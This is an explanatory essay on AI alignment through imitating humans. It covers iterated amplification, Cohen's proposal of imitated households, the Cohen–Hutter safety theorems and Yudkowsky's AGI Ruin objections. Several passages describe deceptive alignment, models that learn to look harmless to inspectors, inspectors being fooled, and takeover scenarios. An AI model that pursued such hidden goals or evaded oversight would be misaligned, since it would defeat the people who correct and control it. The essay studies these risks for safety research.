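Splitting can also separate facts that matter only together. Say one assistant notices that nearly all the tests include a request for sources. Another, in a different branch, notices that the raters checked facts only when a prompt included such a request. Together, these findings suggest that the chatbot may have learned to be truthful only when someone asks for sources. But the first assistant reports only that the chatbot recognizes most tests, and the second reports only that raters checked 12,000 answers, so the researcher at the top never sees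 the connection.

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), gives an example that suggests a partial remedy. A person defending a computer network asks about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Our researcher could ask about interactions too, but ten answers make 45 pairs, and she would have to tell her assistants which details to preserve before she knew which ones mattered.

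Christiano and colleagues thought that many hard tasks could be divided. As an example, they split a comparison of two public transit designs into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into narrower matters such as waiting times, maintenance and interest rates. They argued that the division needn't be efficient, because even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something better to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that a human team couldn't do in parallel, and they avoid office politics.

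This is a good argument wherever more help produces at least some improvement. It doesn't cover questions on which ten copies do no better than one, and the last subquestion in the chatbot example may be one of these. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes it as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed.

### The 2018 experiments

In October 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the first experiments with the method, which they had carried out at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether a model could learn reliably from a target that changes as the model improves, without seeing a correct answer to the full question. They used five small computing problems and replaced the human with a program that knew how to split each problem.

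In one of them, the model had to follow a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items, $\sigma$, and say where item $x$ would be after $k$ shuffles. For 13 shuffles, the program used the identity

$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{6}(\sigma^{6}(x))\big)$$

To find where $x$ would be after 13 shuffles, the program asked the model where $x$ would be after six, then where the item in that position would be after six more, and looked up the last shuffle. At first the model answered at random, so the program could solve only cases of two or three shuffles, which need only lookups. Once the model had learned those, the program could use it to solve cases of four to seven, then eight to 15, and eventually up to 63.

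To consult the program less often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the program chose subquestions and combined answers. This second model then produced the training data for the first. The number of calls to the original program stands in for the amount of human work the method would need.

| Problem | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Find an item after many shuffles | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
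| Find a variable defined by other variables | Find those variables, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a point | Move to a point on the way to the label and ask again | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest distance between two points | Find the first step, then ask for the distance that remains | 24,000 |

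The method solved all five problems, though it needed somewhat more training steps than ordinary training on correct answers and about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification called the program only a few thousand or tens of thousands of times. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls, but thought that learning to split a task would generally still take much less training than learning to do it.

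They also measured how errors accumulate from easier questions to harder ones. The model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier ones they depended on, because it needed several correct replies at once. If two replies are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 98% of the time.

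The experiments showed that the loop can train a model without an external score, but they used a short program for splitting shuffles in place of a human. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which they would do it. The experiments also did not seriously test safety, because the program had no values that could be lost and no assistant could persuade it to do anything. OpenAI said that it planned to use real people later. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification among the methods that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

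The trained model doesn't have to follow the steps that produced its training data. Christiano and colleagues expected it to find shortcuts and thought this was important, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But HCH is attractive partly because every step is a small piece of human work that another person could read. The distilled model answers without showing those steps, so a user needs some other way to check whether it still matches the tree of people it was trained to imitate.

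### Hubinger's assessment

In 2020, Hubinger assessed imitative amplification only in combination with two methods of inspecting the model for failures of inner alignment.

In the first method, the amplified human examines the model whenever the training target changes, using tools that reveal what happens inside the model and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The amplified human always has at least as much help as the people whose answers the model has learned to copy. Hubinger warned that the model might still become stronger than the system it copies, because it has to compress that system's work into a form that uses less computation. Even an amplified human stronger than the model might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

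His second method makes the inspection part of training. The model learns both to match the amplified human's answers and to lower the amplified human's estimate of the chance that the model will do something catastrophic. This could prevent deception from developing, but it could also teach the model to look harmless to the inspector, since training rewards that.

Hubinger suggested that inspectors could check a model for myopia instead of trying to recognize deception itself. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and not by the answer's consequences, so it has no reason to deceive anyone for later advantage. He hoped that myopia would be easier to verify than honesty, though verifying it would still require tools for understanding models.

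He was cautiously favourable about the method's competitiveness. He thought that imitating human language would probably be an efficient way to train systems for decision-making and other mainly intellectual work, though not for fine motor control. Whether the result would be good enough depended on what HCH could do. If hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, the method won't be competitive, however safe it is. If people can always break a hard problem into easier ones, it should succeed. He added that only the trained people who supply the data need to be able to do this.

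Hubinger's conclusions therefore depended on conditions that mostly concerned the inspectors. The people being imitated still supplied the aim, but he relied on other people with AI help to check whether the model had adopted it.

### Exact copies and rough ones

Yudkowsky had already raised this point in his 2018 challenge to Christiano, who inserted replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky said he would more or less trust Christiano himself with control of the universe, expecting him to hand it back, and thought a civilization of Christianos could do nice things. But he thought the proposal failed whether the copies of Christiano were exact or rough.

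Yudkowsky concluded that a machine able to imitate a human exactly would probably be smarter than any human on Earth. As in his example of the Go master Shusaku, an exact imitator needs its subject's skill and also has to reproduce everything particular about the subject. Even a person, who is much cleverer than a pocket calculator, can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

If he is right, the safe imitation would probably come too late to compete, and its developers would already have a superintelligence that they would have to trust to imitate honestly. Christiano wasn't relying on exact imitation, so he needed another way to keep the system safe.

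A rough copy takes less ability to produce, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could limit its errors to harmless ones, such as being slightly less intelligent than Christiano. He thought even a system that could imitate people with an IQ of 90 for a day, well enough that the imitations stayed decent inside a strange bureaucracy, would be powerful enough to sneak things past its developers. Later rounds are harder still, since the system has to imitate whole groups of imitations without losing the original people's goodness.

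Christiano replied that the copies could "mess up all over the place" as long as they weren't trying to bring about something harmful. He wanted less intelligent copies to be less useful but no less aligned. He was working towards this through informed oversight and techniques for improving a model's worst behaviour. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer examines a weaker model's actions and can see some of its reasoning, for example through a second model that shares the first one's weights and explains what the first is doing. The other techniques try to find the situations where a model is most likely to do harm, or to show that there are none. He considered both problems hard, and said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed".

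Both techniques need an overseer who is more capable than the model. Amplification is supposed to provide one in every round, because H working with many copies of the last model should be smarter than the next model. The induction can start only if the first model is weaker than H. A rough imitation of H might be weaker, but if Yudkowsky's argument is right, an exact one can't be. Christiano's plan therefore has to use rough copies and rely for safety more on oversight than on resemblance to H, which makes the case for its safety weaker than the case for the copycat's.

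This part of the exchange stems from the fear that a rough copy hides an optimizer with its own goal. Cohen and Hutter later rejected that fear, but their arguments concern systems that learn to imitate humans. They apply most directly to the first round of amplification and less clearly to later rounds, where the model copies a system that behaves unlike any human.

Christiano had also considered catching dishonest imitators by comparison. As Yudkowsky understood this older plan, developers would train a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and ask a real person whenever the predictors disagreed. He tried to estimate the cost. Suppose a dishonest predictor needs to shift only one millionth of its probability from what the person would really say to messages that serve its own ends. Each comparison with a real person then lowers its odds against an honest predictor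 by about one part in a million. To outweigh a million such predictors, the developers need about 14 million comparisons:

$$(1-10^{-6})^{14{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-14} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}200{,}000}$$

If every comparison takes a day of human thought, the total is about 38,000 years. Yudkowsky said he might have the figure wrong, and Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of comparisons per dishonest predictor would be enough. But Christiano had by then become pessimistic about large collections of predictors. He agreed that a method a million times slower than its rivals was useless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal.

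Yudkowsky's other main objection applies even if every copy is good. He compared the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The man doesn't understand the replies, so if the room ordered food from a restaurant, his own tastes wouldn't influence the order. Similarly, good people who each work for a day could jointly carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their goodness wouldn't influence the plan.

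His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. He imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then disappear. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the technique unless they were running some larger program without understanding it. If they were, they couldn't tell whether that program was using the technique for good or evil.

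Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming good parts always make a good whole. He thought systems become misaligned because something in them is searching for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such search and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one. He conceded that well-meaning agents could build a harmful search by accident, in which case amplification would have failed. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. The experiments he published that October couldn't settle it, because the program that took the human's place was already written to divide every problem.

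## Cohen's proposal to run many imitated people

Christiano planned to use rough copies of people and have an overseer catch their faults. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), the machine learning theorist Michael Cohen proposed a simpler approach. A system would learn how a group of people behave, and its developers would then run many fast copies of it. No copy would be smarter than the people it imitated, so any extra capability would have to come from the copies' speed and number.

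### A household at a computer

Cohen imagined several people living in a house with a computer. The computer shows them images, videos and audio files, and they respond by typing. Their keystrokes are the actions to imitate, and whatever the computer shows them between keystrokes is the situation. He wanted happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. They would take turns at the keyboard so that whoever was on duty would be rested. One commenter pointed out that an imitated person can't get a hug, and Cohen replied that this was why he would imitate a household.

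The system compares many possible policies and picks the one that is most probable given the recordings. Once the developers are satisfied with it, they freeze it. A frozen policy takes little computing power to run because the system no longer has to track the alternatives. Cohen assumed unlimited computing power at this stage and said a real system would need approximations. He thought running the copies would be safe given enough recordings.

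Cohen wanted the copies to stop anyone from building an unsafe AI. They might do this by coordinating and policing the world's laboratories, or by forming what he called a singleton, a single authority that nobody can effectively challenge. Their tasks might include monitoring people and computers, hacking, writing code, making money and managing other copies. He preferred a flexible hierarchy to the fixed tree of HCH because managers could move copies to wherever they were needed.

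Cohen was sure that seven billion copies would be enough, because there would be one to watch each person on Earth. He thought further discussion might persuade him that a thousand would do, or even ten if they could earn the money to pay for more. Wei Dai, the most persistent questioner in the thread, doubted that the copies could take control without starting a war, and worried that so much power would corrupt the real people in charge. Cohen thought those people could keep control in this arrangement, which he called "a dictator's dream", because they would decide what each copy saw and could reward it almost for free.

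Policing needs many watchers of ordinary competence, and twice as many can watch roughly twice as many people. Research sometimes needs an idea that nobody in the household has had, and running more copies of the household may not produce it. But mistakes in policing do more damage, because a copy that polices the world has to act on its own judgement, whereas a copy that does research can hand its work to people who are free to ignore it.

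Dai had already considered imitating people to speed up philosophy, and he saw difficulties there too. Philosophy mattered to him because, as *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains, a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of the future's potential value. In the discussion of that post, he warned that models of philosophical reasoning might fail on entire classes of problems that nobody had yet recognized, which tests therefore could not cover.

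Another commenter on Cohen's post suggested imitating AI safety researchers and having the imitations solve the remaining safety problems, whereas Cohen had proposed using imitated people as a police force. The same commenter guessed that simple versions of the method had about a 40% chance of producing a system that contained its own planner.

### Whether the imitation would come too late

Dai's main objection was about timing. He argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is much harder to build than a machine that is merely as capable as a person, and that it requires expensive data specifically about people. An RL agent can be dangerous with a cruder understanding of people, because it has to expect them to resist its plans but doesn't need to know in detail what they value.

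Cohen thought an imitator of a household would be about as hard to build as an RL agent that plans to take over the world. The agent needs a model of the world, including its people, and the imitator needs a model of what the household's members know about the world. The agent also has to predict how people would respond to plans it rejects, while the imitator only has to predict what the household does in situations that actually arise. Cohen accepted that an RL agent needs less data than an imitator for chess, and somewhat less for driving. But he thought that taking over the world would require a good model of how people reason strategically and how to fool them, and he suspected that this was his real disagreement with Dai.

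Dai replied that an agent can model people only in as much detail as its task requires, whereas an imitator may spend much of its effort learning quirks, such as which mistakes a person tends to make or which pictures bring back old memories. Cohen expected an imperfect imitator to get these details wrong first, and he didn't think such errors would be dangerous.

They also compared how well the two systems could trick a particular person with a fraudulent email. An ideal RL agent could model the target and test different messages on the model. The imitator would model a member of the household, who has only a vague idea of the target. Cohen agreed that the agent would do much better. He thought it mattered more whether a careful team could get useful imitators working before a reckless team had an agent capable of taking over the world.

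Cohen roughly estimated that if the careful team has $f$ times as much computing power as the reckless one, and both systems are equally hard to train, the careful team could have about $f$ human-level copies running when the reckless team succeeds. A tenfold lead would give it ten copies, far fewer than the thousand he hoped might be enough. But training takes much more computing power than running a finished model, so once the careful team stops training, it can use those computers to run many more copies. Dai pointed out that the reckless team could meanwhile sell AI for jobs that don't require a model of people, and buy more computers with the profits.

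Neither of them had measurements to settle the matter, but Cohen's estimate shows how much his plan depends on a large lead, and on the careful team having it.

### Planning first, human limits later

David Krueger raises a worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that would remain even if the careful team won the race. A learner biased toward simple explanations will probably come to contain a planner, but one that doesn't plan exactly as people do. For example, a researcher who wants a better test result works until the evening and then goes home. The learner might infer her aim but not the limits on how far ahead she looks or how much she cares. Without those limits, the planner would have reason to keep acquiring computers to improve the result.

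In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger said he feared superhuman planning because it is probably simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen answered that the recordings would rule it out. The hypothesis that the household plans without limit predicts that the household will do something drastic, such as trying to take over the world. The recordings show the household doing nothing like that, so the hypothesis loses probability.

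This can happen very quickly. Suppose the correct hypothesis gives each recorded action a probability of 0.9, and the hypothesis of unlimited planning gives it 0.5. After 100 actions, the odds of the wrong hypothesis against the correct one have changed by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{100} \approx 3\times 10^{-26}$$

Cohen conceded that a hypothesis with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal might survive longer, but he didn't think a system built on it would be very dangerous.

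Krueger called this a very good argument, but he wasn't sure how decisive it was. Cohen had in mind a learner that weighs a list of hypotheses, while Krueger was thinking of a neural network. A network might discover planning in general before it learned how people limit their plans, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

Another commenter described how that period might never end. Once a network contains a planner with the wrong aims, more training could make those aims more human, but it could also make the planner better at predicting what a human would do and copying it. Both changes improve the imitation, and the commenter thought the second was more likely. Cohen's calculation doesn't exclude this planner, because the planner acts like the household in every recording. Cohen agreed that larger versions of current methods could produce such a planner, and hoped that penalties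 for computation that is slow or uses a lot of memory would remove it before anyone used the system.

A reader of *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggested instead training a judge to tell the imitation from the person. People rarely try to take over their laboratory, so the judge should notice if the imitation tries to. To detect subtler plans, the judge might need to see the imitator's internal workings. Krueger didn't expect anyone working to a deadline to have a good enough judge.

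### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Later in the discussion with Dai, Cohen described a version that never freezes. Before each action, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the household does next. If the estimate is above a set amount, the system lets the household choose.

Dai noticed that because the copy runs much faster than people do, whoever steps in hasn't seen what it has been working on. They have to read its recent history, perhaps the last hundred actions, and carry on from there. The copy predicts what people in this position would do, so it behaves like a programmer with amnesia who relies on notes. Cohen accepted this and withdrew his earlier suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook. He thought they could still write programs, since a single action could be a large piece of code with good comments. Amnesia would be a greater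 handicap in research, where a project can take months and people learn a good deal along the way.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) had already described learners that keep every plausible hypothesis and ask a human when these disagree. For example, if all the Soviet tanks in the training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, the learner would ask about a sunny photograph of an American tank. Such learners were efficient only with simple sets of hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses had to be correct. Another of the paper's eight research topics was "robust human imitation". The aim was a statistical guarantee that a system trained on one person's answers would eventually answer new questions as that person would.

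Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied a similar rule to imitating a person whose choices are partly random, in a world that never restarts. In earlier theory, the learner could start over after a failure, but someone who sells software by email, for example, can't restart a relationship with a client.

Their system gives each hypothesis about the person a weight, and updates the weights whenever the person acts. It then takes the leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it:

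$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{leading}} \pi'(a)$$

These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the person. Suppose an experiment has failed and the system has two leading hypotheses about a researcher.

| | Rerun the experiment | Inspect the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
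| Lower of the two | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The system reruns the experiment with probability 0.5, inspects the data with probability 0.3, and asks the researcher to choose with probability 0.2.

If hypothesis 1 is correct, she inspects the data in 30% of the cases where the system asks her. The total probability of inspecting the data is then $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36$, or 1.2 times her own probability. In general, if the system asks with probability $\theta$ and the correct hypothesis is among the leaders, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be if she were choosing. An action she would never take keeps a probability of zero, so if she would never attempt a takeover, the system won't either, even if another leading hypothesis predicts one. The factors of $1+\theta$ multiply over many decisions, so the system also needs to ask less and less often.

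The parameter $\alpha$ determines which hypotheses count as leading. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all heavier hypotheses. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the lightest does not qualify, because 0.1 is less than $0.2 \times 1$. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses and makes the system more cautious.

If an event such as a disaster would have been very unlikely with the person acting throughout, the main theorem gives an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. That limit shrinks towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the person. The theorem assumes that the person's true policy is among the hypotheses, and that the world responds in the same way whoever chose the action. It covers the case where the true policy always stays among the leading hypotheses, which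 has probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true policy's initial weight.

Another theorem limits the asking. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then on average

$$\sum_t \theta_t^3 \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so asking has to become rare, although it may never stop completely.

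Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The system had about half a million hypotheses about her. A client would leave once the evidence was 100 to 1 that the recommendations weren't following the client's tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the system asked her for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so she made only about 4% of the recommendations herself.

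The theorems guarantee far less than this. With 17 possible actions, an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ and equal starting weights, the limit on the sum is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The system could stay within that limit even if it asked at every step for longer than any computer will ever run. With the same numbers, the limit on disasters is below one, even for a single step, only if the probability that the person would cause the disaster is less than about $e^{-6\times 10^{16}}$. In practice, the guarantee protects against things the person would never do, but gives almost no protection against things they would do very rarely. Cohen and colleagues were disappointed by how fast the limits grow, and didn't know whether better ones were possible.

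The assumption that the true policy is among the hypotheses is a bigger obstacle. In theory, including every possible computer program would satisfy it, but no one can search them all. Cohen and colleagues wrote that the assumption is infeasible in many real settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. The system asks only when its hypotheses disagree. If a researcher would stop an experiment after a certain warning, but every leading hypothesis predicts that she would continue, the system continues without asking.

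Cohen, Hutter and colleagues later proposed the same rule for language models in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025). They describe all the leading models as RL agents penalized for departing from a model that only predicts text. They argue that the penalty is unreliable when the predictor is Bayesian, which means it averages over its hypotheses. Suppose hypotheses with a thousandth of the total weight assign probability 1 to a trusted person taking some harmful action, and the rest assign it probability 0. The average is 0.001, so an agent that takes the action incurs a one-off penalty of $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward would outweigh. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the 2021 rule, a single leading hypothesis that gives the action zero probability is enough to forbid it, whatever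 the reward.

### Why Cohen and Hutter think plain imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025), Cohen and Hutter defend imitators that never ask for help. Their basic argument is that a system that let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of any person. Training pushes a capable learner towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who predicts extinction has to justify every step of how it would happen.

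The argument is strongest for ordinary work. Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, but that is partly because nobody has been able to, and the recordings can't show what people would do with that much power. A commenter on Cohen's 2019 post had already warned that people who are harmless among equals often become dangerous when they gain power. Billions of copies policing the world would have such power, unlike a copy writing code for a supervisor. As Cohen and Hutter say, few people would choose extinction even with that much power, but this doesn't rule out lesser abuses.

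They then answer six arguments that an imitator might cause extinction anyway. One, which they call the attention-director argument, comes from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about next, so a predictor may contain a part that makes those decisions to make predictions more accurate. That part might conclude that it could predict better if it first took over the world and used all the world's resources.

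Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think its choices affect the world. It has only ever seen them change a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. Even a model of the world that includes people and computers doesn't specify what would happen outside if the part chose differently, unless it adds a piece of theory that nothing in the part's experience supports. The simpler view, that its choices affect only the calculation, explains everything it has seen. A computation could in principle affect the outside world by making the hardware malfunction, but the part would have to cause the first malfunction before it had any evidence that it could.

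This reply is persuasive for a system that makes one prediction at a time and is judged only on that prediction. It depends on the part having no goals beyond the current prediction. Cohen and Hutter argue that the part exists only because it makes predictions more accurate, so modelling later events would be wasted effort.

Cohen and Hutter's answer to Krueger develops what Cohen had told him in 2019. As they present it, Krueger's argument is that "achieve this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so the learner may adopt it wherever people happened to act optimally. They reply that a theory has to fit all of the learner's data together, and that a theory on which people act like perfect planners in a few situations and like people in the rest is more complicated than one on which they always act like people. They add that nobody has ever planned optimally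 in the sense that leads to a takeover. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working very hard, but is easy to distinguish from someone who seizes the world's resources to get the wording right.

If a slightly different explanation would fit the data better, they expect an advanced learner to find it. That is a good reason to think planning without human limits won't last, but it doesn't cover the period that worried Krueger, before the learner finds the better explanation. The danger depends on whether a planner could use that period to protect itself from further training.

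Hubinger and colleagues had described such a planner in 2019, in their argument about deceptive alignment. It imitates people during training so that training doesn't change its goals, then pursues those goals once it is deployed. Cohen and Hutter object that the examples in that work concern RL agents, and that nobody had shown the same would happen in an imitator. The planner would also need two beliefs that predicting people doesn't require: that it runs on a computer that will still exist after the next training step, and that the system produced by that step will still be "it".

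Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that training should remove the planner, either by replacing it with something that always approves or by putting its parameters to better use. To pass as a human, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner only has to approve that part's answer every time, which they say a rock could do equally well. The planner can't prevent its removal, because each training step adjusts a great many parameters and the planner's only real choice is whether to approve.

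The planner and the imitating part might share parameters, which would make it harder for training to remove the planner and leave the imitating part. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If its training continues with pictures alone, it gradually gets worse at recognizing artists. They expect the planner's abilities to decay in the same way, but they admit that this depends on the network's design and that their argument isn't conclusive. The argument also assumes that the planner adds nothing to the imitation. If the same planning helps the network predict how people plan, as the commenter in 2019 feared, training would tend to keep it.

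Christiano had suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere were supplying its data and would later insert errors that served their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data is easier to explain without such beings. Gwern Branwen had written a story in which a model comes to think it is the AI in a tale about a takeover, and continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so an accurate imitation of the author wouldn't write a plan that worked. They also reject Yudkowsky's more recent argument about planning routines inside an imitator.

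They conclude that regulators should restrict AI agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, but can treat imitation learners more leniently. Today's leading language models don't fit neatly into either group, because developers first train them to predict human text and then reward them for results.

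## Yudkowsky's objection in AGI Ruin

Christiano and Cohen both planned to train systems on records of what people type and choose. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published in June 2022, Yudkowsky argued that such records leave out most of the thinking behind them. This argument is one of the reasons he lists there for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to kill everyone.

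Item 32 deals with imitation. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Words show only the surface of human thought. People never expose what lies underneath, so no dataset can contain it.
2. A system that learns only from the words therefore learns from an impoverished part of the thinking that produced them.
3. Such a system can become powerful only if it contains an intelligence that figures out the humans behind the words.
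4. A system that contains such an intelligence no longer works as imitated human thought.

Yudkowsky concludes that training a powerful system entirely on human words is hard and probably impossible, unless the system imitates humans only in its outward behaviour. He posed a similar dilemma in 2018 about exact and rough copies of Christiano, based on how much ability it takes to copy a person. In AGI Ruin, his objection is instead that the data omits most of what the system would need to copy.

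### A proof without its scratch work

Suppose a mathematician wants to show that $n^4+4$ is never prime when $n$ is a whole number above 1. She starts by factoring a few cases on scrap paper:

$$2^4+4 = 2\times 10, \quad 3^4+4 = 5\times 17, \quad 4^4+4 = 10\times 26, \quad 5^4+4 = 17\times 37$$

She notices that every factor is one more than a square, guesses the general rule, and works out how to prove it. Then she throws the paper away. Her published proof begins "Add and subtract $4n^2$" and continues:

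$$n^4+4 = (n^2+2)^2-(2n)^2 = (n^2-2n+2)(n^2+2n+2)$$

A language model in training sees the claim and the word "Proof", and has to assign a probability to what comes next.

Yudkowsky is right that the page omits the thinking, since nothing on it explains why anyone would try $4n^2$. He overstates the point a little, because mathematicians also write lecture notes and forum answers in which they work through small cases, and these end up in datasets. But they rarely write down how they noticed a pattern like the squares, and she may be unable to describe how she did.

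The model may fill the gap because it has memorized the line, since this factorization is well known, but that won't help with a new theorem. It may guess from the way proofs usually open and give the right line a probability of 0.001. Or it may do the algebra and give the line a probability of 0.6. Training scores the model by log-probability, so the loss is $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9 nats, for the guess and about 0.5 nats for the algebra. Over millions of proofs, that difference favors any change that makes the model better at mathematics. A small model may still never get beyond guessing, and such a model is the weak system in Yudkowsky's argument.

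To reach 0.6, a model must find the factorization and also predict how this author would present it, since she could equally have written down the two factors and multiplied them out. So something in the model figures out the human, as item 32 requires.

The step from there to "no longer an imitation" is the weakest. The model has to supply the missing thinking, but it might do so much as she did, by trying small cases and looking for a pattern. It might also use a method that no person would. Either way it predicts the same line, so we can't tell from a successful prediction which method it used. Yudkowsky's next item is that an AI's thoughts are alien "on a staggering scale", and item 32 depends on something like this. He mostly asserts it there, on the grounds that nobody knows what happens inside a model like GPT-3 and that it is very likely strange.

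If Yudkowsky is right, the safety argument for Christiano's copycat fails, because the model may contain an intelligence that works out what the user would do. Correct predictions would then show that this intelligence understands her, but not that it shares her aims or will keep following her example outside training.

Some readers took item 32 to mean that imitation can't produce powerful systems. One commenter thought Yudkowsky meant only that imitation fails as a safety proposal, and Yudkowsky agreed. He said imitating human thought can certainly produce a powerful system, and in the limit it produces a powerful optimizer that figures out how to imitate people.

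### Checking the output

Even if a system's resemblance to a person doesn't justify trusting it, developers might still check its work. Yudkowsky also rejects this approach for any system powerful enough to matter.

Yudkowsky thinks a proposal matters only if it makes possible a "pivotal" act, one that stops everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but considers it a mild overestimate of the power required. He argues that a much weaker system would be safe only because it could do so little, and that it wouldn't stop a less careful laboratory from catching up.

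Items 28 to 31 give his reasons why people can't check such a system's output:

- People can't examine all the options it considers, because it is smarter than they are in the domain where it works.
- Its outputs have their effects in the real world, which people understand only partly, so they can't tell from a plan whether its results will be good.
- Its plan works because it has learned something people don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to trace what the plan will do.
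- If it understands its situation, it can choose outputs that mislead its inspectors, including about how intelligent it is.

He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could inspect every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

The proof about $n^4+4$ is a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim. Any reader who knows some algebra can multiply the two factors and confirm that their product is $n^4+4$. The smaller factor equals $(n-1)^2+1$, which is at least 2, so neither factor is 1. This check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, or on whether the author was honest, human or far cleverer than the reader.

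Suppose someone proves that a certain training method never produces a deceptive model. A reader can check every line of the proof and still not know whether its definition of deception covers what real networks do. Yudkowsky's objection applies to judging whether the mathematics describes real systems, which a good deal of alignment research requires.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano disputed Yudkowsky's claim that humans could not check alignment research done by AI. He thought the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in practical research and development verifying work is much easier than producing it "in virtually every domain". He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He thought AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research and by giving convincing demonstrations that unaligned AI is dangerous. OpenAI's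 later plan for an automated researcher depends heavily on his being right about verification.

### The textbook from the future

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats alignment as possible in principle. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work reliably, he says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

His example of such an idea comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through a function called the sigmoid, which transmits training corrections badly from layer to layer. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so over ten layers the sigmoids alone can shrink a correction to less than a millionth of its size:

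$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The replacement, called a ReLU, is just $\max(x,0)$. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so it passes the correction on unchanged. Researchers took decades to discover and popularize it. Yudkowsky expects people to face their first dangerous AGI with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

Imitations of today's researchers would start with the same inferior ideas, the equivalent of sigmoids, but they might discover the better ones sooner. McAleese's field of 600 people would do 60,000 researcher-years of work in a century. The thousand copies considered earlier, working at ten times human speed, could do that in six years if nothing slowed them down. But the textbook is valuable partly because its authors could test their ideas, fail and try again. Yudkowsky thinks that people will have only one try at running a system intelligent enough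 to kill everyone if it is unaligned. More copies would allow more thought before that try, but not a second try.

Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but disputed that researchers can learn little before it. They already had small-scale models of alignment failures, and no method yet met their standards for understanding the insides of networks. Yudkowsky had argued that many problems will first appear only after systems have learned to deceive their operators, and that the deception will hide these problems. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance too. If they fail to solve it, they will never reach the later problems, and if they solve it, they can study those problems without deception hiding them.

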